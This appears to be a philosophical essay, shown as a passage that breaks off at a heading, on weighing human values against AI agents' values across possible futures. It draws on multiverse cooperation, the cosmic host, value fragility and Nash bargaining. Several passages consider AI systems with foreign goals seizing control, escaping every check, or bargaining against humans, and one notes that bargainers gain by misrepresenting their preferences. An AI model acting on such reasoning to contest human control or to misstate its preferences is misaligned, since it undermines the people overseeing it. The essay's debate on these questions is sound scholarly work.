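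Weighting values by how likely they are to evolve breaks the symmetry more clearly. As Street observed, creatures with the opposite of our most basic values would not have lasted long, so care for offspring would get far more weight than its opposite. One justification for this weighting is that the evaluator should consider the kinds of agents that nature tends to produce, rather than every logically possible agent.

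Weighting possible agents by their likelihood favours whatever helped ancestors leave descendants, including infanticide among lions. It is also unclear how much weight AI systems would get, since their values come from training. Likelihood is an odd reason to give some agents who never exist more standing than others, because a creature that might easily have evolved is no more real than one that almost certainly couldn't have. Likelihood makes more sense as evidence about which agents exist in places that humans can't observe.

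### Values elsewhere in the universe

If the universe is very large, it probably contains many agents whom humans will never meet. These agents would actually exist, unlike merely possible ones, and may care about things now. Oesterheld (2017) argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that people have reason to promote these agents' values even though the two groups can never communicate.

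His argument starts with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty players who think alike must each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. A player who cooperates gives every other player \$2, and a player who defects gets \$5. Defecting pays the individual more whatever the others do. But each player gets only \$5 if everyone defects, compared with \$38 if everyone cooperates. Hofstadter thought that a player who knows the others reason in the same way should cooperate, because they will probably make the same choice. He called this superrationality.

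Oesterheld applies the idea to distant agents who care about what happens here. He imagines someone who wants only to reduce suffering, in a world where little suffering remains. That person can add 1 more unit of value by their own standards, or 100 units by other agents' standards by fostering a happy society with art and science. Choosing the 100 units is evidence that similar agents elsewhere will make similar concessions, some of which will reduce suffering. Many philosophers reject this reasoning because one agent's choice doesn't cause the others' choices.

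Oesterheld thinks all cooperators should maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions. Harsanyi's theorem permits an agent to put all the weight on their own values, but Oesterheld argues that biased weights waste opportunities for mutual gain. He also rejects scaling everyone's utility function to the same range, because some agents would then do worse than without any deal. He prefers weights that give everyone the same expected gain, possibly adjusted for the resources each contributes, and leaves the exact measure open.

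Those weights depend on what the agents know when they set them. In one of Oesterheld's examples, two agents will control a distant cake machine, but they don't yet know whether it makes strawberry or vanilla. One prefers strawberry and the other prefers vanilla. Each can send one portion to himself or 1.2 portions to the other, and a portion is worth 2 units of utility to the agent who prefers its flavour and 1 unit to the agent who doesn't. If they weight their utilities equally and maximise the sum, all the cake goes to whoever prefers its flavour. With both flavours equally likely, each agent can expect 2.2 units, compared with 1.5 if each serves himself. But if they learn that the machine makes vanilla, the strawberry lover gets nothing and would like new weights. Oesterheld thinks both do better to commit to the weights before they find out.

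The deal covers only agents who reason superrationally and care about distant places. Oesterheld accepts that this leaves out young children, animals and philosophers who reject the reasoning, although he cares about them for other reasons. He also says that the agents cooperate to promote their own values. He compares them to an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain who acts like a devout Catholic because the authorities punish anyone who doesn't. A human who helped distant paperclip maximisers as part of this deal would be acting to promote human values, even if the result favoured paperclips.

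Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* describes the ideal as one utility function that reflects how values are distributed among all the cooperators, but nobody knows that distribution. If values were weighted only by how many agents hold them, H would win if agents who shared the human scores for the three futures were more than about 2.3 times as common as agents who shared the AI scores. Oesterheld suggests starting with human values and asking which of them biological and cultural evolution would also favour elsewhere. He reports experiments in which Bain, Hornsey and colleagues asked people how changes such as legalising marijuana would affect society in 2050. Expecting a change to make society more caring and moral predicted support for it most reliably, while expected economic and technological progress mattered much less. If distant agents have similar priorities,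 they may care more about whether the Earth's future inhabitants treat one another well than about whether those inhabitants are humans or AI systems. However, Oesterheld regards the findings as tentative, and humans may be unusual.

Some people object that with so much uncertainty, one should promote only one's own values. Oesterheld replies that nobody knows how common their own values are in the universe either. Human values vary a great deal even on Earth, so nobody has grounds to assume that theirs are the most common. This reply seems right, but while it supports giving other values some weight, it doesn't establish how much.

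Bostrom's draft *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) also looks beyond Earth but relies more on deference than exchange. He defines a cosmic host as one or more beings whose preferences and agreements dominate the cosmos as a whole. The host might consist of advanced alien civilisations, beings simulating our world, superintelligent AI systems or a god. Bostrom thinks it probably exists and may have norms that humans have moral and prudential reasons to respect. One of his comparisons is a train compartment where all the other passengers have asked to keep the window open. A passenger strong enough to close it may still have a moral reason to leave it open.

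Bostrom lists several ways to weight the members of such a community, including one vote per person, per civilisation or per joule of free energy, and extra votes for earlier or more powerful civilisations. He argues that humans shouldn't pick the one they find fairest and insist on it. The actual norms might reflect power. A pluralist may see a reason to get along with powerful neighbours, but their power isn't a reason to think their values matter more. Bostrom's examples of deference, such as a new immigrant who obeys mildly harmful laws, mostly involve low stakes, and they don't show that anyone should accept norms that do grave harm.

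The host's norms could also favour either side of the choice between H and A. Bostrom thinks that human values are fairly easy to satisfy, since people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. If AI systems with unintended goals tend to want unlimited resources, the host may prefer that humans build AI that shares human values. But if AI systems that acquire unintended goals by accident end up with the same goal everywhere, and most members of the host began as such systems, the host may prefer another one. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the whole proposal depends on assumptions about how aliens and superintelligent AI systems think and what they want, and that these assumptions need better support.

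### How many types of values there are

An evaluator who doesn't know how many agents hold each set of values might give every type of values the same weight. The result then depends on how she divides values into types. Suppose some AI agents want straight paperclips and others want curved ones, and both kinds give H, S and A the scores in the AI column. The evaluator can count them as one type or two. She can also divide human values, for example by religion.

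| Types counted | Human weight | AI weight | H | S | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 human, 1 AI | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 1 human, 2 AI | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 1 human, 3 AI | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 3 human, 1 AI | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

If human values and AI values each count as one type, each gets half the weight. Splitting AI values into two types reduces the weight of human values to a third, and splitting them into three puts A first. The agents and their values are the same in all three cases.

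The null result has the same problem. Suppose the evaluator merges the two rankings with A last into a single type, "opposed to A", and gives it the average of their scores. The other four rankings remain separate. H and S then total 2.25 each, and A totals 3, because the two rankings that put A last now count as one.

The evaluator could avoid types by treating values as points in a continuous space and spreading the weight evenly, but she would still have to choose how to measure the space. If a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres, an even spread over side lengths puts half the cubes at or below 1 centimetre, while an even spread over volumes puts only an eighth of them in that range. The evaluator could likewise spread the weight evenly over how strongly agents want something or over the square of that strength, and neither is obviously the fair choice.

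### Possible paperclip makers and possible people

Counting possible agents' values can favour not creating those agents. Carlsmith considers whether to create a paperclip maximiser called Clippy, who wants paperclips to exist and doesn't care who makes them. Suppose there is enough metal for 1,000 paperclips, and building Clippy would use a fifth of it. There would be 800 paperclips if she were built, and there could be 1,000 if she weren't. By Clippy's own values, the best option is to make the 1,000 paperclips and not build her.

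The same could be true of A. If its AI agents wanted only paperclips, they might prefer a world that had machines without preferences instead of AI agents. The evaluator could avoid this conclusion by counting an agent's preferences only in futures where the agent exists. But then she might create Clippy for Clippy's sake, and Clippy would wish that she had made paperclips instead.

The difference between wanting to exist and wanting the world to be a certain way also matters for the philosopher John Rawls's original position. *Original position arguments* (2024) describes this as a hypothetical situation in which nobody knows their place in society. In 2012, Carl Shulman discussed a version that includes potential people. The parties then don't know whether they will exist, and their choice depends on what they care about.

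Suppose first that they care only about their own satisfaction, which is 0 if they never exist. Let there be $K$ potential people, and let $n(X)$ of them exist in future $X$ with average satisfaction $M(X)$. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the $K$ expects

$$\frac{n(X)}{K} \times M(X) = \frac{T(X)}{K},$$

where $T(X)$ is total satisfaction. They therefore rank A first, S second and H last, as the earlier formula for total satisfaction did. If they knew that they would exist whichever future came about, they would use the average instead, and H and A would tie. Including potential people thus gives a large advantage to large populations. The parties would even prefer a one-in-a-million chance of a future with 100 billion billion satisfied inhabitants, and otherwise an empty world, to A for certain, because the gamble offers a thousand times the expected total.

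Now suppose that they care about how the world goes whether or not they are in it, as Clippy does. If they could have any possible values with equal probability, every future would have the same expected score, which is the null result again.

### Infinitely many agents

The proof that agents' preferences cancel assumed a finite number of pairs, but there may be infinitely many possible agents. If infinitely many agents have the same positive weight, the total for every future can be infinite, and if they all have zero weight, every total is zero. The evaluator can make the preferences cancel by pairing each agent that prefers H to A with one that prefers A to H. But because both groups are infinite, she can also match two agents that prefer H with each one that prefers A, which seems to leave H ahead. Weights that shrink along the list of agents, such as those based on simplicity, can have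 a finite total, but they aren't equal. Oesterheld assumes finite numbers in his calculations and expects that a solution for infinite cases would preserve most of his conclusions.

Some problems would remain even with a satisfactory way to add infinite totals. In *Problems for Impartiality*, Russell (2022) imagines a dangerous material that threatens two planets. If people leave it alone, there is a 1/3 chance that the first generation on both planets will suffer, a 2/9 chance that the next two generations on both will, a 4/27 chance that the next four will, and so on. If they bury it, the suffering comes later and lasts twice as long, but it affects only one planet, chosen at random.

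If leaving the material alone would make one generation suffer on two planets, burying it would make two generations suffer on one. If leaving it would harm two generations on two planets, burying it would harm four on one. In each case, the same number of people suffer under both options, so if everyone counts equally, the options seem equally good. But burying the material seems better because it reduces everyone's risk. The first generation's chance of suffering falls from 1/3 to 0, the next two generations' from 2/9 to 1/6, and the following four generations' from 4/27 to 1/9. The pattern continues forever.

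Russell concludes that equal concern for people at all times conflicts with two other plausible principles taken together. One, which is much like the third assumption of Harsanyi's theorem, is that an option is better if it gives everyone a better prospect. The other is that two options are equally good if they are certain to turn out equally well. He thinks equal concern might be the principle to reject, but he isn't confident. An evaluator who rejected it could count distant generations for less than nearby ones, but she would then need to explain why the agents closest to her should count for more.

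## Openly favouring one's own values

An evaluator can explain why the agents closest to her should count for more by saying that she cares more about them. She could go further and rank all futures by what she values on reflection, while admitting that a different childhood or evolutionary history would have given her different values. If she holds the human values in the table, she ranks H first, S second and A last. She doesn't claim that her ranking is objectively correct, or that an AI agent with the opposite ranking is mistaken.

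An evaluator can justify preferring H by what it contains, such as friendship and music, or by the fact that it satisfies her own values or those of her kind. Suppose a drug would make everyone, including her, want only paperclips. If she only wants the future to satisfy whatever values she has, she can take the drug and then welcome A. If she cares about friendship, she will refuse it, because afterwards nobody would have friends, even if everyone was satisfied. An evaluator who cites friendship favours human values in result, but she doesn't give them extra weight for being human. One who cites her kind favours them in justification too. The AI agents may see little difference, since the first evaluator cites friendship only because she happens to value it.

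### Carlsmith's resolution

Carlsmith resolves his dilemma about altruism by accepting that altruists will impose their own will on others to some degree. Altruists have an idea of which lives and experiences are worth having, and they offer these to others as Johnny Appleseed offered apple trees, with no higher authority to back them. They needn't force these on anyone, and if some agents don't want them, they can turn to agents who do.

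Altruists who openly favour their own values are less impartial than many altruists hope to be, though Carlsmith notes that this depends on what impartiality means. A baker who sells bread to anyone who wants it treats all her customers alike, even though she does nothing for people who need shoes. Similarly, an altruist of this kind would help anyone who wants the things she values, but would do very little for Clippy, which wants only paperclips.

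Carlsmith therefore adds that people should do a lot to help others on their own terms, especially others who already share the world with them. The boy who wants a games console should usually get one. This is partly out of direct concern for him, and partly because agents with very different values can still gain from peace, trade and common institutions. Carlsmith doesn't think cooperation is all there is to morality, because cooperation alone would neglect creatures too weak to offer anything in return.

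The evaluator's own values can include a concern that AI agents get what they want. Let $h(X)$ and $a(X)$ be the scores of a future in the human and AI columns of the table, and let $c$ be the share of her concern that goes to the AI agents' wishes. She then ranks futures by

$$V(X) = (1-c)\,h(X) + c\,a(X),$$

which gives $1-c$ for H, 0.7 for S and $c$ for A. H comes first if $c$ is below 0.3, S if it is between 0.3 and 0.7, and A if it is higher. At 0.5 she agrees with the evaluator who gave the two columns equal weight, but only because she happens to care that much about the AI agents. Favouring one's own values therefore doesn't commit anyone to a future with only humans in it.

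A subjectivist may wonder what distinguishes altruism from other preferences. Carlsmith asks whether curing diseases is so different from collecting stamps. He notes that in everyday life almost everyone wants the cures, while hardly anyone else cares about the stamps. Altruists also care about what happens outside their own minds, even if they never hear of it. But a paperclip maximiser cares about paperclips it will never see, and a tyrant may care about his reputation after his death. Popularity doesn't reliably distinguish altruism either. In a world of paperclip maximisers, a new paperclip factory would be more popular than a cure, and an altruist who would still work on the cure there can't be motivated by its popularity.

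Carlsmith also asks why people who try to serve everyone's wishes should give no weight to their own. Pluralists have particular reason to take this question seriously, because the person evaluating futures is an agent too, and her values count like anyone else's. But this argument only justifies counting her values as one person's among billions. If she ranks futures mainly by her own values, she gives them far more weight than that and needs another defence.

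### Taking the side of one's own kind

The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended favouring humans in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published in 2006, after his death. He was answering the charge of speciesism, which holds that favouring humans because they are human is like favouring white people because they are white. Williams thought that people often make this charge from an imagined cosmic point of view, from which humans are no more important than anything else. He denied that there is such a point of view, so humans are neither important nor unimportant to the universe. They are important to one another, and Williams thought they need no further justification for acting on that.

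He also thought the comparison with racism was weak. Racists have rarely given "because he is white" as their only reason. They have added false claims about intelligence or character, as if they knew that skin colour was not enough. But "she is a human being" works as a reason by itself, for instance for pulling a stranger out of a river.

Williams then imagined benevolent and far-sighted aliens who come to know humanity well and conclude that the world would be better without it. If some humans agreed with them in the name of impartial reason, Williams thought the question to ask those people was which side they were on.

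This is a powerful question, but people also ask it in ethnic wars, where someone who refuses to join in her own side's crimes has a good answer. Most of us would also condemn a person who preferred his own race, even if he had no false beliefs about the others. The aliens are also about to kill people who already exist, and those people could object whether or not they thought human values deserved special weight. If the aliens only asked humanity to have fewer children and leave the distant future to others, the argument would rest on loyalty alone, and many people would find the case much less clear.

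A related argument compares humanity to one's children. Most parents wouldn't let anyone kill or sterilise their children in order to replace them with kinder, cleverer and happier ones. They can admit that the replacements would score better on any general measure of value, because their preference isn't based on one. Someone may feel the same about humanity, and reject A even if its AI agents were better than humans in every way.

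People who hold this view can still accept change. They may be happy that apes evolved into humans, since each generation descended from the last and nobody pushed the apes aside. They would feel differently if the apes had kept llamas for meat, and the llamas had grown wise and good, peacefully sterilised the apes and inherited the planet. They seem loyal to a line of descent more than to a type of body. That makes it harder to say whether AI systems belong to the line, because people build them and train them on human writing. Barnett compares granting AI systems some control of the future to granting it to human children, who don't share their parents' exact values either.

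Feeling a loyalty strongly isn't enough to justify acting on it. Many people feel an urge to hurt those who oppose them, and that urge may be as deeply rooted as love of family, yet they try not to act on it. Someone who defends loyalty to humanity must therefore say that she endorses it on reflection. If she does endorse it, a subjectivist has no further objection. But her loyalty is mainly a reason against A. S has 5 billion humans in it, and a parent can want her children to live on without wanting them to be the only people alive.

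### Making room for strange minds

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group founded by Yudkowsky, argues in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023) that human values are not narrow, so favouring them need not be narrow either. Many people would be glad of a future full of strange minds enjoying themselves in ways no human could understand. But this openness is itself a human value, and AI systems with other values need not share it. If people stop trying to shape the future because they want to be tolerant, they may leave it to agents that would not allow such variety.

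If Soares is right, pluralism is itself one of the competing values rather than a neutral position above them, and it will shape the future only if someone who holds it has some influence. A paperclip maximiser that gained control wouldn't make room for agents with other values, whether they loved music or wanted to make staples.

In the discussion under the post, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, pointed out that humans care at least a little about what weaker creatures want, even when those creatures are powerless. He saw no good reason to be confident that AI systems would not care even that much. Soares restated Christiano's case as an argument from a single example. Humans are the only minds of this sort that anyone has seen, and they turned out slightly kind. On this argument, allowing for the accidents of human history might reduce the chance of kindness arising again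 to 10 per cent, but hardly to 0.1 per cent.

Soares doubted that humans are kind in quite the sense Christiano meant. He said he might pay five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but that if he could, he would rather do it in a way that eventually led the fish to learn what friendship is. Christiano replied that most people who wanted to help a creature would consult it, and would try something else if it hated their plan. This puts the two on opposite sides of Carlsmith's dilemma, since Soares would steer the fish towards something he values, while Christiano would be guided by what the fish want.

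One commenter loathes factory farming and would spend much of his own money to end it, yet a future without any chickens wouldn't trouble him, and he doesn't think adding chickens would improve a perfect world. Someone can be kind to existing creatures without caring whether there are more like them. An AI that was kind to humans in this way would treat the present generation well but might not care whether there was another. Another commenter asked why an AI with a trace of human kindness shouldn't also have traces of other human tendencies, such as enjoying an enemy's suffering.

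These doubts give an evaluator less reason to rely on AI systems to look after everyone, but they don't show that she must keep humans in charge. If she values room for many kinds of minds, she has reason to side with an AI that shares that value against a human dictator who doesn't.

### Barnett's charge of arbitrariness

In April 2024, Barnett wrote in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* that the attempt to privilege human values over AI values seemed to him "largely arbitrary and baseless, from an impartial moral perspective". He expects AI systems to be conscious, even if they don't want what humans want, and to absorb human moral and social concepts from their training data. He vehemently disagrees with the values of many humans but still thinks they should keep their legal rights. He sees no reason to treat an AI system with objectionable values differently, or to have much faith in human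 kindness by comparison.

The strongest form of the objection is that the evaluator can explain why she favours human values but cannot justify doing so. She prefers the human future because she was born human, and an AI agent prefers the other future for the same kind of reason. If neither can name a difference that the other has to accept, then she could prevail only through power, and stating her preference openly does not make it fairer. Similarly, most people who openly favoured their own sex or nation in sharing out the future would get little credit for honesty.

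Later in the same post, however, Barnett defends his special concern for people alive today, which many would call arbitrary. He answers that "morality is itself arbitrary: it can be anything we want it to be", and that he chooses to value existing humans substantially, though not overwhelmingly.

The two claims are compatible, partly because he uses "arbitrary" in two senses. When he calls it arbitrary to privilege human values, he means that doing so treats cases differently without a relevant difference between them. When he calls morality arbitrary, he means that people's values are up to them. Someone can consistently hold both that impartial morality gives no support to human values and that nobody is obliged to adopt impartial morality.

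But the second claim greatly weakens the first. If Barnett may choose to give extra weight to existing humans, someone else may choose to give extra weight to friendship, or to human descendants. His criticism still applies to people who profess impartiality and favour human values anyway, but not to those who never claimed to be impartial. For example, a utilitarian is inconsistent if she says that only total satisfaction matters but prefers H to A without asking how satisfied anyone is.

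Barnett could reply that he gives his favourites limited weight, while other people seem willing to give AI values none. That is a reasonable complaint about degree, and the formula with $c$ can accommodate it. He might also say that he is partial to people he knows and loves, whereas "human values" is an abstraction. This distinguishes his view from one based on the human species, but not from the view of someone who loves particular things and hopes they will survive.

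The claim that morality can be anything we want is also overstated. Nobody can simply decide to care more about paperclips than about her children. Even a subjectivist may discover on reflection that she has been wrong for years about what she has reason to do.

### Convictions that come from upbringing

Barnett's objection concerns the agents who lose out. In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen raised a difficulty for the person who holds the values. Cohen chose to study at Oxford when he could have gone to Harvard, and at Oxford he came to accept the distinction between statements that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements whose truth depends on how the world is. He later noticed that most philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard rejected the distinction.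 He had no reason to think he was cleverer than they were or had heard better arguments. He would very probably have rejected the distinction too if he had gone to Harvard, yet he went on accepting it.

Cohen thought the same was true of religious and political convictions, including the egalitarian ones he owed to growing up in a communist family in Montreal. It seems irrational to hold a belief while knowing that it comes from one's upbringing and that people raised differently have equally good reasons for denying it. But someone who gave up every such belief would have few left, and Cohen was unwilling to say that nearly everyone is irrational.

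A subjectivist can escape part of the problem. Cohen's example is about a belief that is true or false whatever anyone thinks, so learning that he holds it because he studied at Oxford weakens his evidence for it. A subjectivist doesn't regard her deepest values as evidence of anything. A man who met his wife at university would probably have married someone else if he had studied elsewhere, but knowing this gives him no reason to doubt that he loves her. Realists find Cohen's problem harder, for much the same reason that they find Street's argument hard.

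The comparison with marriage is incomplete, because the man doesn't ask anyone else to love his wife, whereas an evaluator who chooses H decides what the world will be like for everyone, including agents who would have wanted something else. Most people's values also rest partly on factual beliefs, such as whether animals feel pain or whether an AI system is conscious, and Cohen's argument applies fully to those beliefs. If a person ranks A last because everyone she grew up with assumed that machines feel nothing, she has good reason to check that assumption before relying on it, whatever she thinks about the status of values.

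### How the trusted group shrinks

So far "one's own values" has meant human values, as if all humans had the same ones. Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, examines what happens if they don't. He starts from Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, meaning that a future whose goals don't reliably inherit the details of human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth". For example, the future might consist of one excellent experience repeated for ever if the designers left out boredom, or of people living in machines that fed them pleasant illusions if they left out contact with reality.

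The closest thing Carlsmith has seen to a formal argument for this is an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Two sets of values may agree closely about ordinary options, but a very powerful optimiser searches far beyond these, where the two sets disagree. Someone with one set of values should then expect the option that scores highest by the other to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter.

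Suppose, for example, that the world has 100 units of resources, split evenly between producing joy and producing novelty. Leo cares only about the amount of joy, $j$. Maya needs both, and her score is $\sqrt{jn}$, where $n$ is the amount of novelty. Leo now moves resources from novelty to joy.

| Units moved by Leo | Joy | Novelty | Leo's score | Maya's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
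| 10 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 49 |
| 40 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 30 |
| 50 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

While Leo has little power, the difference between his values and Maya's barely affects her, but she loses everything once he can move everything. Value is fragile in this way only if its parts are of little use without one another. If Maya simply took the average of joy and novelty, she would score 50 in every row, whatever Leo did.

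It is also unclear whether real mistakes would be of this kind. Carlsmith quotes the researcher Katja Grace's comparison with faces. A face without a nose doesn't look like a face, so one could call faces fragile, but computer programs trained on pictures of faces almost never generate one without a nose. An AI that learned its values from human examples might similarly get many details slightly wrong without dropping a whole dimension.

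If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky suggests, human values could endanger the future as well as AI systems. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with an endlessly repeated perfect experience, or with life inside a machine that supplied one. By Yudkowsky's standard, they would ruin the future as thoroughly as a paperclip maximiser. Utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible agree on most practical questions today with those who want only to prevent suffering, but with unlimited power the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer to leave it empty. Even people who wanted only bliss might disagree about exactly what it is. Selfishness is another source of conflict, since two complete egoists with identical characters still want different people to benefit.

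So the evaluator who began by trusting humans and not AI systems has to narrow the group to humans whose values match hers, and if the match must be exact, she may be the only one left. Even her own values might change slightly if she reads a book, falls in love or even has indigestion, so to be safe she must take control of the universe now. She would be doing what the AI in Dai's example did when it froze a list of everyone alive at one moment, except that her list would contain only her own name. She might still worry about how unlimited power would change her.

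Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky accepts this conclusion, but the argument changes the running example. H scores 1 by human values in the table, but if one group of humans controlled H and optimised it hard for their own version of those values, everyone else might score it at 0. Let $p$ be the chance that whoever controls H has values close enough to the evaluator's. H is then worth $p$ to her, while S is still worth 0.7 if nobody in it has that much control. She should prefer H only if $p$ is above 0.7. The fragility of value can therefore be an argument for sharing the world with AI systems, even though it sounds like an argument for keeping them out.

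### Where the shrinking could stop

Humans have similar brains and bodies, so after enough reflection their values might converge closely enough for each to trust the rest. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He adds that the usual reason for expecting AI values to go astray also applies to humans. Events tend to correct people's false beliefs about the world, but nothing similar corrects values that develop in an unusual direction. A moral realist could reply that the moral facts provide the correction, though it would then be harder to explain why AI systems wouldn't converge too.

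Perfect agreement may not be necessary, because people already trust future selves whose values differ from their present ones. Hardly anyone refuses to read a novel for fear that it might change her values. People expect to change, and are content to do so through experience, argument and affection. Other people's values probably also fall within the range they would trust in their future selves. This seems to me the best reason to think that the last steps of the argument are wrong, since it doesn't rely on everyone agreeing in the end.

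Some values need only limited resources. If Leo has no use for more than 60 units of joy, he can leave Maya 40 units of novelty without losing anything, and she scores 49. Many human wants seem to be limited in this way, and the universe is large. But this helps only if nobody powerful has unlimited wants. Carlsmith also asks whether designers could give AI systems limited wants. If they could, having limited wants wouldn't be a reason to trust humans in particular.

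It would also help if Leo cared a little about whether Maya got what she wanted. Suppose he gives her score a weight of 0.2 and his own joy a weight of 0.8. His best choice is then to produce about 98.5 units of joy and 1.5 of novelty. He gives up very little, and Maya's score rises from 0 to about 12, roughly a quarter of her maximum. A little goodwill can help a lot when one side has nearly everything, but it doesn't help anyone whose wishes Leo hasn't noticed or doesn't recognise as wishes.

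The last possibility is that nobody optimises so hard. Carlsmith observes that people have never needed exactly the same values to live together. They rely on laws, incentives and nobody being strong enough to impose their own vision on everyone else. Giving any single agent complete control, human or not, would be frightening, which suggests that concentrated power is part of the problem. But Carlsmith doesn't think that dividing power is enough. A world divided among agents that maximise staples, thumbtacks and paperclips might be little better than one controlled by a single such agent, and humans with nothing to trade or fight with might have no place in it. People with good values need enough power to protect themselves, but they don't need all of it. Carlsmith also defends liberal norms for living with agents whose values differ.

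### Ordinary population growth

Barnett draws a different lesson in a comment under Carlsmith's essay. He agrees that people can expect poor treatment if every powerful agent is wholly indifferent to them, but he rejects the stronger claim that each additional powerful agent with different values makes one's own situation worse. If humans have different values from one another, that claim implies that ordinary population growth is bad for everyone already alive, since every birth reduces their share of power. Barnett doubts that he would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion. He also doubts that he would be better off among 8 billion humans than among 80 billion agents of human ability, nine-tenths of them AI systems. He allows that adding the AI systems could go badly if they were warlike, stayed outside human culture or formed a natural coalition against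 humans.

The reply works because a smaller share can still be a larger amount. If $n$ agents divide total resources $R(n)$ equally, each gets $R(n)/n$, so newcomers make the others richer whenever $R(n)$ grows faster than $n$. More people have so far meant more inventions and more trade, which supports Barnett. But Carlsmith's argument was about agents who could rearrange a galaxy, which none of those people could do. Ordinary population growth doesn't show what would happen if one member of the population escaped every check.

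If the resources within reach are fixed in the very long run, $R(n)$ eventually stops growing, and each newcomer then leaves less for everyone else. How much that matters depends on what people want. Humans are one in eleven of the inhabitants of S. Someone who wants a good life for herself and her descendants could easily give S a score of 0.7 if it is rich and peaceful. Someone who wants as much of the universe as possible devoted to human ends might give it 0.09, the human share of the population, and would count every new neighbour with other values as a loss.

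## Agreeing on fair terms instead of ranking values

An evaluator can look for terms that agents with different values could all accept, instead of asking whose values are better. Even someone who counts every neighbour with different values as a loss may prefer a treaty to a war. Catholics and Protestants learned to share towns without agreeing about the Mass, and humans and AI agents might likewise divide up the solar system without agreeing on whether friendship matters more than paperclips.

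Social contract theorists take this approach to government. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, their basic idea is that if everyone subject to a set of social arrangements agrees to them, the agreement shows that the arrangements are, for example, legitimate or just. The entry also describes some recent versions in which the parties don't have to adopt an impartial point of view first. Each agrees for their own reasons, whether selfish or high-minded. This suits pluralists, who doubt that everyone should share one set of reasons.

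### Nash's bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for two-sided agreements in 1950. It starts from what each side gets if they fail to agree, which economists call the disagreement point or threat point. Let $h(X)$ and $a(X)$ be the human and AI scores for outcome $X$, as before, and let $d_h$ and $d_a$ be the scores without an agreement. Among the outcomes that leave neither side worse off than no agreement, the Nash bargaining solution is the one that maximises

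$$(h(X) - d_h)(a(X) - d_a).$$

Suppose the two sides can agree on any of the three futures or on a lottery between them. If they fail to agree, a ruinous war would leave both with 0.

| Agreement | Human gain | AI gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin toss between H and A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| S | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 |

S wins, and no other lottery does better. *Bargaining Solutions* (2026), a set of lecture notes, explains that Nash characterised the rule of multiplying the parties' gains as the only one that satisfies all four of his axioms. The first, the Pareto condition, rules out an agreement if another would be better for one side and no worse for the other. The others require that sides in identical positions gain equally, and that the outcome doesn't change with the units each side uses to measure its gains or with the removal of options the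 parties would not have chosen.

Multiplying scores avoids two of the problems with adding up preferences. The parties need no exchange rate between human and AI scores, because if AI scores ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, S would still have a higher product than the coin toss (4.9 against 2.5). Adding the 97 extra human futures, which changed the top choice from S to A under equal variance, would leave S in first place.

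But the rule needs no exchange rate only because it leaves out how much a gain matters to each side. Suppose a man in agony and a man with a mild headache bargain over ten painkillers. If each man's score rises by the same amount with each painkiller he receives, and neither gets any without a deal, the rule gives them five each. An evaluator who thinks the agony should count for more has to justify that on grounds outside the rule.

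The parties also have to decide who counts as a party. If every agent bargains separately, the rule multiplies all their gains together. With ten AI agents for each human, the agreed outcome changes from S to a lottery with about a 70 per cent chance of A and a 30 per cent chance of S. Agents can therefore still gain by copying themselves, unless the two groups first agree to bargain as groups.

### What happens without a deal

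The result depends even more on the disagreement point. Suppose humans are in control and H will come about unless they agree to something else. Their score starts at 1 and a deal could only lower it, so H stands. Likewise, if A will come about unless the AI agents agree to something else, A stands. Whichever side already has what it wants keeps it, even though the values and the rule are the same in both cases and nobody has claimed that either side's values are better.

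Most real cases would fall in between. Suppose that failure to agree leads to a contest that humans win with probability $p$, after which the winner gets its favourite future. The disagreement point is $p$ for humans and $1-p$ for the AI agents. The two sides settle on S only if $p$ is between 0.42 and 0.58. If humans have an 80 per cent chance of winning, they will refuse S, because it gives them 0.7 and they can expect 0.8 from the contest. The Nash solution is then a lottery with about a 52 per cent chance of H and a 48 per cent chance of S, which gives humans an expected payoff of 0.86 and the AI agents 0.33. Both do better than they would by fighting, but the deal largely preserves the advantage humans already had.

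Even with an equal starting point, the rule can give lopsided results. The philosopher Richard Braithwaite applied Nash's theory to ethics in a 1954 lecture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* describes this as the first formal use of game theory on an ethical problem by a professional philosopher. In his example, two neighboring musicians, Luke and Matthew, disturb each other when they play at the same time. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* gives the Nash solution as 1/14 for Luke and 13/14 for Matthew.

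In the usual version of the numbers, Luke gains 6 from playing alone, compared with both playing at once, and 3 from listening to Matthew. Matthew gains 8 from playing alone and only 1 from listening to Luke. If Luke plays for a share $t$ of the time, the product of their gains is

$$(3 + 3t)(8 - 7t),$$

which is largest when $t$ is 1/14. Matthew gets nearly all the time because Luke quite likes listening and Matthew doesn't.

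The same could happen to tolerant humans. Suppose failure to agree would still leave both sides with 0, but humans came to appreciate A and rated it at 0.5 instead of 0. The agreement would move from S to a lottery with about a 58 per cent chance of A, and the human score would fall from 0.7 to 0.58. Humans would end up with less, even by their new values, because they had learned to like A. This gives each side a reason to pretend to be harder to please than it is.

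### Behind the veil

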